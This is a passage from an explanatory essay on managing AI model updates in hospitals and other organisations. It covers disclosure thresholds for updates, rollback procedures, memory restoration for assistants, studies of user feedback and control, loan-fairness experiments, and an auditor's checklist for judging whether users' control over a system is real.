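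Hatherley argues that unexplained changes in advice cause trouble even when they come from colleagues or clinical guidelines, in reply to the objection that it is unfair to demand more of software than of them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. A colleague can also answer questions about a change of mind, and advises on far fewer patients than a widely used model does.

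Hatherley considers several remedies, including an explanation that compares two versions on similar patients and an "update card" that lists changes in a model's accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly suggests releasing each new model with an updated description of how it behaves. But comparative explanations may only approximate the real reasons, a card describes the model in general rather than one puzzling score, and both give busy people more to read. Hatherley concludes that simple, readable models may often be the best choice where the stakes are high. The pneumonia model supports this view, since the log shows that one number changed, which accounts for the whole rise from 9.1% to 11.1%.

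Even then, the explanation has to reach the doctor. Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can fail: nobody may have recorded the change, the doctor may be unable to get to the record in time, or the record may be too technical to use. Users of commercial language models are often in the worst position. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which discusses people who turn to these models for emotional support, notes that users typically have no record of what an update changed and no way to decline it.

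### The stroke triage example

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care. It recommends whether to treat the patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitor them and reassess, based on information such as brain scans, the patient's age and the time since the first symptoms. Doctors have very little time to decide, so they depend on what they have learned about the system in eight months of use.

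A software upgrade to the hospitals' CT scanners then alters the scans. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the update does not count as a substantial modification. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. Staff also notice a different pattern of alerts at night.

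Four days later, a patient needs a transfer, but a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) keeps them under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the update. In a real case, an investigator would have to ask what the registrar would have done differently if they had known. A registrar who remembered the old version might, for example, dismiss an unusual recommendation to transfer as a glitch.

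### A rule for when to tell users

If a provider announces every update, users will soon ignore the announcements. If it announces none, they will end up like the registrar. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for updates that keep a system within its approved limits. The provider chooses several measures of how the system behaves, records them at release and measures them again after each update. It then calculates the distance between the two sets of results, and tells users about the update if

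|a₁ − a₀| + |b₁ − b₀| + |c₁ − c₀| > ε

Here a, b and c are the measures, 0 marks their values at release, 1 marks their current values, and ε is the threshold. The formula adds the sizes of the changes, whether they are rises or falls. Ferrario and Hatherley also allow other ways to calculate the distance.

With invented numbers, the stroke update might look like this:

| Measure | At release | Now | Size of change |
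|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are right | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| The same for patients over 75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Distance | | | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.08, the provider has to tell users, although overall accuracy has risen.

Providers have to compare each version with the original release, because small changes add up. Suppose each update raises the share of older patients recommended for transfer by 0.03 and changes nothing else. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one always gets a distance of 0.03 and never sends a notice, even after ten updates have raised the share from 0.20 to 0.50. The distance from the original release is 0.03, then 0.06, then 0.09, so the third update triggers a notice.

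Once users have received a notice, the rule should measure change from the last version they were told about, instead of from the original release. Suppose doctors learn of the rise to 0.29 and get used to it, and the next update returns the share to 0.20. The share then matches the original release, so the current rule requires no notice, although the doctors face a drop of 0.09. Small changes would still add up under the amended rule, because its baseline moves only when a notice goes out.

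### Choosing the measures, weights and threshold

A provider can give some measures more weight than others. If the two measures for patients over 75 count double, the distance in the example rises to 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.19. If they count half, it falls to 0.055 and the provider does not notify users. Whoever sets the weights should therefore do so before seeing an update's results. Measures in different units also need a common scale, or a change of two minutes in waiting time would outweigh any change in accuracy.

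Averages can hide changes that matter to users. If a new version of the model switches its recommendation from treatment to transfer for 30 patients and the opposite way for 30 others, the share recommended for transfer stays the same. The provider can catch this by also measuring the share of past patients whose recommendation differs between the two versions.

Chance can also cause false alarms. If each result for patients over 75 comes from a fresh sample of 100 people, the distance will exceed 0.08 about half the time even if the model has not changed. Running both versions on the same past patients avoids this. The hospital should still watch the live results, because its patients may change.

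Ferrario and Hatherley say that no single method determines the right measures or threshold, and they want providers to document their choices. If an update falls below the threshold, the provider has to answer for treating it as unimportant. But a provider may prefer a high threshold, since frequent notices make its product look unstable. The hospital should be able to set a lower one for its own staff. To choose it, the hospital could show frontline doctors four past updates, with distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.13, and ask which they would have wanted to know about. If they choose the last two, the threshold should be between 0.04 and 0.09.

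### What to tell doctors, managers and auditors

Ferrario and Hatherley recommend different notices for different roles, all linked to the same record. For the stroke update, they might contain the following:

| Reader | Content | Place and time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The system now recommends transfer for 25 in 100 patients over 75, up from 20, and is right less often for this age group | On the triage screen, beside the recommendation |
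| Manager | With 400 such patients a year, expect about 20 more recommendations to transfer; a list of staff who have not yet seen the notice | Before release, in time to arrange ambulances |
| Auditor | Both versions, the reason for the update, the test results, the measures, weights and threshold, and who received which notice when | In the permanent record |

In their own sample banner for doctors, transfer recommendations for patients over 75 "may differ from previous behaviour", and a tap opens the details. A doctor in a hurry needs to know, without tapping, whether the model now recommends transfer more or less often. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports a similar preference from interviews with 13 practitioners with experience of deploying models. They wanted monitoring tools to suit the field in question and to give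 clear, unambiguous information that people could act on. However, they worked in machine learning, so the interviews are only indirect evidence of what doctors want.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want users or their organisations to acknowledge notices, so that an investigator can establish who knew what. They treat decisions made after an acknowledged notice as made under conditions of appropriate reliance. This gives too much weight to a tap on a screen. A registrar who dismisses a banner at three in the morning may not have understood it, and the acknowledgement could then mainly shift blame onto the registrar. The hospital should treat an acknowledgement as evidence only that the notice was delivered.

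### Do notices work?

Nobody has tested the rule with users, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests of different kinds of notification to future work. Two other studies offer some evidence on what people notice and what helps them.

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each participant worked on eight searches, and the program secretly picked one of two models for each search. The newer model was much better at ranking correct matches near the top, and it returned an average of about 20 results per search, compared with 378 for the older one. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

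Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had and 62% of cases where it had not. The better model also helped them less than it might have. They found 62.6% of the correct matches in its results and 56.1% in the older model's, but the share of their chosen matches that were correct barely differed. The participants were new to the system, so the experiment does not show what a doctor would notice after months of use. But it gives hospitals little reason to assume that staff will notice an update without being told.

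In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification website learned only that a "new model" was available, and could switch between it and the old one for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. They also developed conflicting theories about the difference. One thought the new model read words on the photographs, and some thought the old one was slower, though both took equally long. The users needed to know more than that the model was new, but no comparison group received a fuller notice, so the study can't show how much one would have helped.

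Showing people examples seems to help. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct the moves of a software agent in a simple game where it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program produced a new version of the agent. One group received a text notice and had to accept the new version. The other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw the board they had just used for corrections, some a random board, and some the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

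When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board, even though the researchers had told participants that updates could make the agent worse. The familiar board was better for judging whether an update had improved play on that board. The groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, so a hospital should not choose between notices by asking staff which they like.

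The hospital could include in each notice a few past cases on which the old and new versions disagree most. It should also state how many patients the change affects, because extreme examples make a change look bigger than it is. The study is a limited guide to medicine because the participants were not experts and the game had a known score. The group that received the text notice also had no choice to make, so the study does not show how well people judge an update from a written notice.

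A test of notices has to measure what people do as well as what they believe. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that people's stated beliefs about an AI system can change while their reliance on it does not. The hospital could show a notice to half of a group of volunteer doctors, then give all of them the same practice cases. A doctor may correctly say that the system now recommends more transfers for patients over 75, but still treat those recommendations as before.

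### Restoring more than the model file

If an update does harm, the hospital may need a rollback, returning the deployed system to an earlier recorded state. Restoring the old model file may not be enough. Suppose version 3 of the pneumonia model takes blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, but the hospital has since switched its data pipeline to millimoles per litre. A high reading of 180 now arrives as 10. The restored model processes this as 10 milligrams per decilitre, an impossibly low reading, and calculates a score without any error message.

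Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) plan for this in *Phorecaster 365*, which describes a design for a system that forecasts medicine sales. The system keeps each earlier model with its input definitions, calibration, input data format, and the scheme that groups products and regions. Without that scheme, a company that had moved a town to another sales region could restore an old model and feed it the wrong region's history.

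To undo a change to the pneumonia model, the hospital would need to have kept the earlier pipeline, admission threshold and alert text. For a language-model assistant, it would need the earlier instructions, document library and any stored memory, and it could return to the earlier language model only if the provider still offered it. The hospital also has to check other systems that use the output. In the surgical department described earlier, staff may have adjusted the patient alarms to suit the new risk estimates, so restoring the old estimates would make the alarm settings wrong again.

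Rolling back a model does not undo what people have already done with its output. If a planner has ordered 500 boxes of a medicine because of a faulty forecast, the order remains in place. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design therefore keeps the faulty forecast on record and issues a correction that identifies the affected versions and the follow-up needed. They have tried only the forecasting part, on synthetic data, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rollback works.

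### Undoing what an assistant remembers

Some language-model assistants store notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. Suppose a benefits office's assistant stores a false note that the office no longer accepts paper forms. Deleting the note may not remove the claim, because the assistant may have repeated it in later summaries.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that saves a snapshot of an assistant's entire memory after every change. A user can restore a snapshot by its number or by typing a request such as "go back to before the note about paper forms". For a typed request, the program searches short descriptions of the changes and picks the version that seems to fit best.

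Restoring an assistant's earlier memory works far better than telling it to ignore what it has learned since. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers to questions about the earlier state scored 36.1 out of 100 after a rollback, compared with 2.3 when the researchers gave only the instruction and left the memory unchanged. The models in these tests were small, and stronger ones may follow such an instruction better.

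Finding the right snapshot is much less reliable. On a set of long conversations called LoCoMo, the program's first choice was right 20.5% of the time, and the right version was among its top five 38.9% of the time. On a second set, Su and colleagues give two different figures for the first choice, 33.4% and 39.4%. A wrong choice is harmful because the program deletes all later versions when it restores an earlier one. Users of such a tool should see and confirm the chosen version before the program restores it, and should keep a separate copy of the current memory.

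ChronoMem does not undo actions outside the memory. If the assistant has told 40 claimants that paper forms are no longer valid, the office has to contact them. ChronoMem updates any separate search index only after it has restored the memory, and that update can fail, so the office should ask the assistant about paper forms again to check that the false note is gone.

### A rollback procedure

The hospital should decide before release who may act on each warning sign. For version 4 of the pneumonia model, it might set these rules:

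| Trigger | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| One score makes no sense | Any doctor | Disregard it and report it |
| Several scores make no sense in one shift | The senior doctor on duty | Switch the model off |
| The weekly comparison finds a changed score for a patient without asthma | The IT department, with the committee's advance permission | Restore the earlier state |
| Version 4 adds more than 15 admissions in three months | The clinical safety committee | Review the edit and decide |

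The hospital should also rehearse the rollback before release by restoring the earlier state on a spare server and rescoring 50 past patients. Every score should match the one in the log.

In an invented sequel, the IT department installs a new data pipeline on 20 April, and it sends glucose in the wrong unit. The weekly comparison reruns each patient's original record through a stored copy of the complete earlier system. On 27 April, it finds changed scores for patients without asthma. The hospital then takes these steps:

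1. Stop using the score. The senior doctor switches the model off, and doctors decide without it.
2. Save the evidence. The IT department copies the current model, pipeline, settings and logs before it changes anything.
3. Restore the complete earlier state. This means version 3 with the old pipeline and the settings that went with them. IT rescores the 50 test patients before it switches the model back on.
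4. Tell the users. Version 3 scores asthmatics too low, so the notice has to include this and the temporary rule that every asthmatic sees a specialist. If version 3 is the baseline, the original disclosure rule would require no notice here, although doctors have spent weeks getting used to version 4.
5. Follow up the decisions. The log shows 20 patients with scores from the faulty week. An analyst recalculates them with version 4 and the correct glucose readings, and three fall on the other side of the admission threshold. One patient may have been in hospital needlessly, so a doctor reviews whether they still need to stay. The other two went home with scores that were too low, and a doctor calls them the same day. The hospital tells all three about the error and records what happened to them.
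6. Find the cause on a copy of the system. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a study of updates to personal AI assistants, temporarily undoes changed instructions and reruns the failed cases to see what to repair. The hospital can do the same with its components. Version 4 gives correct scores with the old pipeline, and version 3 gives wrong ones with the new pipeline, so the pipeline is at fault. Restoring only the model file would have brought back the asthma fault and left the glucose fault in place.
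7. Release the repaired system. The committee approves version 4 with the old pipeline, and doctors receive another notice.

*Safe Personal RSI* keeps the current version in use if no new version passes its tests. That is a sensible default when the current version works, but during an incident the current version may be causing the harm. If neither version 3 nor version 4 had passed the test on the 50 patients, the hospital should have left the model off.

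## Judging whether users' control is real

The hospital now has a procedure for changing its model, recording each change and undoing it. Its doctors could still have little control, for instance if the committee rejects everything they propose or the provider's next update erases their corrections.

### Four tests of control

An outsider can judge users' control by asking four questions:

- Effect: when a user makes a change, does the system behave differently in the way the user intended?
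- Duration: does the change still work after the next update?
- Refusal: can users refuse or reverse changes that other people make?
- Responsibility: do people answer only for what they had the power and information to affect?

An auditor can check whether a user's correction works by rerunning saved cases with and without it. Suppose a hospital's doctors propose 60 corrections in a year. The hospital releases 15 of them, 10 have the intended effect, and 6 still work after the provider's next update. The hospital can truthfully report that it acted on a quarter of the proposals, but only one in ten made a lasting difference. A low share doesn't prove that the doctors' control is a sham, because reviewers should reject bad proposals. The auditor should read the reasons for the 45 rejections and find out what happened to the 9 released corrections that failed or stopped working.

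A control on the screen may also do less than its label suggests. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 systems in which AI agents carry out tasks for a user. Some require the user to watch while the agent works on a sensitive website, but the user may still not pay attention or be able to control what the agent does. Users also can't tell from a stop button alone whether the agent will halt at once or finish its current step, or what will happen to the steps it has already taken. The paper recommends that independent evaluators check whether such controls work as expected.

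Users' power to refuse changes needs some limits when many people share a model. If any doctor could block any change, one doctor could keep the asthma fault in place for everybody. But each doctor should be able to object to a change before release and get an answer from someone with the power to reverse it. If nobody has ever objected, the auditor can't tell whether the procedure works, so the hospital should rehearse it.

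To assess responsibility, the auditor can list what each person answers for and what they can see, change or stop. The registrar in the stroke example answered for the decision not to transfer the patient, but nobody could show that the registrar knew about the update. The hospital has to supply the missing information or place the responsibility elsewhere.

### Users can be wrong about their own influence

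Asking users whether they have control is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people checked software that supposedly found human faces in photographs. The researchers had actually prepared all the results by hand, with errors in 18 of the 90 pictures. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

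Some participants only said whether each result was right. The others also corrected the boxes drawn around the faces, and the researchers told them that the software would learn from their corrections. This second group trusted the software less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, held steady or fell. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suspect that correcting a mistake takes effort, which makes the mistake easier to remember.

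In the 2020 experiment, only the people who corrected the boxes expected the software to learn, so the effects of correcting and expecting could not be told apart. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated them in the first of three new experiments, which had 107 participants and held the software's accuracy at 80%. Expecting the software to learn made no detectable difference. People who corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how the software had changed over time, although it had not changed. The paper's abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but its detailed results show no significant effect on trust and only a borderline one on perceived accuracy (p = 0.050). Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the new result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

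In the other two experiments, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and showed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, either among the 144 online workers in the first experiment or the 94 students in the second. All groups came to think that the program was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

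Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program their own view. This is plausible, but only the text program explained its answers, so the experiments can't show which factor caused the difference. Participants also had to give feedback throughout, whereas most real users give it only when they want to.

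In the first of the 2026 experiments, the researchers told some participants that the software was learning, although it used none of their feedback. As a check on the deception, these participants rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback", giving it an average of 4.71 out of 7, slightly above neutral. This is the most useful result for an auditor because it suggests that an organisation could satisfy many users with a feedback button that does nothing.

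Trust is also a poor measure of control. It did not change significantly among the 74 health workers who actually changed a diabetes model through its training data. Lower trust is an improvement if users had trusted a faulty model too much.

### People accept a model they can adjust

Many people stop using a forecasting model once they know that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use such a model if they had a little control over it. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

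In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
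|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The differences between the last three rows were not significant. People wanted some control, but they hardly cared how much.

Participants who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. Their forecasts could have improved even if the adjustments didn't help, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse. If the model had been less accurate than its users, offering them the same control would have led more people to worse decisions.

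If a vendor lets doctors move each pneumonia score by up to two percentage points, an asthmatic patient with a score of 3% can get 5% at most, and a hospital with a 10% threshold still sends the patient home. The doctors may like the model better, but they can't correct the fault that matters. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than their own judgement. A hospital that chooses between products by surveying its staff may therefore favour the one with a slider, even if the slider has little effect.

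### When lay users adjust a loan model

Users with more power can make a model worse, as two groups of loan studies found. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, asked 388 people online to judge a model that accepted or rejected loan applications. The participants stood in for borrowers and needed no knowledge of lending. The model accepted foreigners less often than citizens, which the researchers measured as

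disparate impact = acceptance rate of foreigners / acceptance rate of citizens

In the United States, a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. This model's value was 0.718, so if it accepted 50% of citizens, it would accept about 36% of foreigners.

Participants could look through 300 applications and suggest changes to how much each variable counted, and 230 participants did so. The researchers applied the changes afterwards, so participants did not see their effect. Pooling all the suggestions raised the disparate impact to 0.814, just above the warning line. Applied individually, the changes of 115 people raised the value, to an average of 0.91, and those of the other 115 lowered it, to an average of 0.63. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on variables such as credit risk and type of loan, so a user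 can evidently disadvantage foreigners without meaning to.

Two problems make the pooled result less encouraging. The researchers averaged the suggestions separately for each application, so different applicants faced different weights, and a bank could not use the result as a rule for new customers. The ratio also rises if the bank rejects more citizens. In the example above, cutting their acceptance rate from 50% to 44% would raise the ratio above 0.8 without any extra loans to foreigners. This may have happened here, because 58% of the decisions that participants marked as unfair were acceptances of citizens.

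Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, followed this up with a more complex model and a larger set of loan data. In one study 58 people marked decisions as unfair and could change the weights of the variables. In another, 66 people did much the same, but the program retrained the model after each piece of feedback, showed them the effect on two measures of fairness, and let them undo their last step. The researchers also built a shared model from everyone's feedback in each study, reversing the outcome of each decision marked as unfair before retraining. The table shows the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted group, so 1 means equal rates:

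| Shared model | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 people: before | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| After using the "unfair" marks | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 66 people: before | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| After using the "unfair" marks | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After using the marks and the new weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The first group's feedback slightly improved all three ratios, but accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The second group's marks improved only the ratio for marital status. Adding their weights made all three ratios worse and pushed the gender ratio below 0.8. The two studies started from different models, so these results do not show that letting people see the effects of their changes did harm. Many in the second group also said that 20 minutes was too short.

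Pooling individual feedback could reverse its effect. On a measure that compares the model's correct and mistaken acceptances across age groups, the second group's personal models became 5% to 7% fairer on average, while the shared model became 13% to 24% less fair. A bank that tests each loan officer's changes separately therefore still has to test them combined.

About a quarter of the 58 people gave feedback that lowered the ratio for gender in their own models, and most of that group also lowered it for marital status and age. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not predict whose feedback would lower the ratio. A bank therefore has no obvious way to pick reliable editors in advance and has to test the changes they make.

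Some of these people may have been pursuing a different idea of fairness. Of the 49 people in the first study who changed weights, 39 changed the weight on car ownership, which the fairness measures don't include. When the researchers asked the second group what fairness meant, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, and 25 chose not putting protected groups at a disproportionate disadvantage. The bank has to decide which of these it wants before it can judge whether anyone's change is an improvement.

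### The case against human oversight

Some critics think that human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such policies assume, without testing the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out the irony that organisations now rely on people to correct algorithms, many of which were introduced to make up for human failings.

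Working conditions also make oversight harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's remark that overseers are on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review". If a loan-servicing reviewer checks 300 proposed account freezes a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a third of the errors, then four customers a day lose access to their money by mistake. That is about 1,000 customers in a working year, even though the lender can show that a human checked every case.

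The objection is that this check makes the agent look safe enough to use, when the lender might not have been able to defend it on the agent's record alone, and that it puts a reviewer's name on each mistake. The reviewer becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology at their own expense, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

The best reply is that the objection applies only to people who approve results one at a time and can change nothing else. If the reviewer could suspend the agent after three wrong freezes for the same reason, and have that reason investigated, each error the reviewer caught might prevent hundreds of others. Removing the reviewer would leave the agent's error rate unchanged, and nobody would be in a position to notice the errors. In the pneumonia case, people recognised that the model was wrong about asthma.

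This reply works only if users' power is real and they can use it well. Half of the people who changed the loan model in the first study widened the gap between foreigners and citizens. More power can also mean more blame, since an employer may ask a doctor why they didn't correct the model when they could have. The burden of proof should therefore lie with the organisation. Green proposes that before public agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. If they can't, the right decision may be not to use it.

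### People without access to the controls

A system can pass all four tests for its users and still treat other people badly. The ward manager who raised the admission threshold to 15% had real control, because the change took effect and lasted as long as the manager wanted. The change may also have suited the staff, but the patients sent home because of it had no say in the decision.

Users may not even see the harm, because some errors leave no record. A bank learns when a borrower fails to repay, but not when an applicant it refused would have repaid. Loan officers who adjust the model in response to the errors they see will tend to make it stricter. Somebody has to look for the errors they don't see, for example by checking whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

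Before building their prototype, Nakao and colleagues asked 12 people who had applied for loans what they would want to know about a decision. The applicants wanted to compare themselves with similar applicants and to see every variable the model used, because they feared hidden ones. One feared the reasoning that "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community". Twelve people can't represent all borrowers, but a list of variables and a few comparable cases would take little work to provide.

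Affected people have control only if they can challenge a result as well as get information, and if the person who hears the challenge can have the system corrected. Suppose a claimant proves that a benefits office's AI assistant gave her the wrong income limit. If the office corrects only her case, other claimants will keep getting the wrong answer. The office should also find out why the assistant gave that answer, search the log for everyone else who received it, and contact them. Claimants' representatives should help approve changes that shift burdens onto claimants, because individual complaints come only after the harm.

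### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should not combine the answers to these questions into a single score, because a well-kept log cannot make up for changes that have no effect. The last column shows which evidence comes from experiments and which is only argument.

| Question | What the auditor does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do users' changes take effect? | Picks ten released changes at random and reruns saved cases with and without each | Experiment: people tended to agree that software used their feedback when it used none (Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026) |
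| Do the changes help without harming others? | Compares the results with the stated intention, for each subgroup and for all changes combined | Experiments: half the users who adjusted one loan model made it less fair to foreigners (Nakao and colleagues), and pooling reversed gains on another (Taka and colleagues) |
| Do the changes last? | Reruns the same cases after the latest update | Arithmetic: in a simple text classifier, a user's correction fades as the training data grow, unless the program compensates |
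| Can users correct faults of the size that occur? | Takes last year's known faults and checks whether the controls could have fixed them | Experiment: an adjustment of 2 points attracted about as many people as one of 10 (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
| Do users understand the controls? | Asks them whether a control affects one case or all later ones | Small observational study: one of eight practitioners understood the SemanticLens slider |
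| Do the stop and undo controls work? | Stops a practice task halfway, restores the earlier state and checks what remains | Review of interfaces: stopping an agent leaves open what happens to actions in progress (Feng, Kim and colleagues) |
| Can users notice and refuse other people's changes? | Asks staff what the last update changed, and follows one objection to its outcome | Experiment: people searching photographs noticed a change of model no more often than by guessing |
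| Can reviewers catch errors at their normal pace? | Plants known errors in a realistic practice workload and counts how many they find | Experiment: typical users of one concept model intervened in about 12% of the cases where it had a concept wrong |
| Does responsibility match power? | Compares what each person answers for with what they can see, change and stop | Argument: Elish on crumple zones and Green on oversight policies |
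| Can affected people get a fault corrected for everyone? | Follows the last ten successful complaints and checks whether anyone looked for similar cases | Argument, with slight support from workshops with 12 loan applicants (Nakao and colleagues) |
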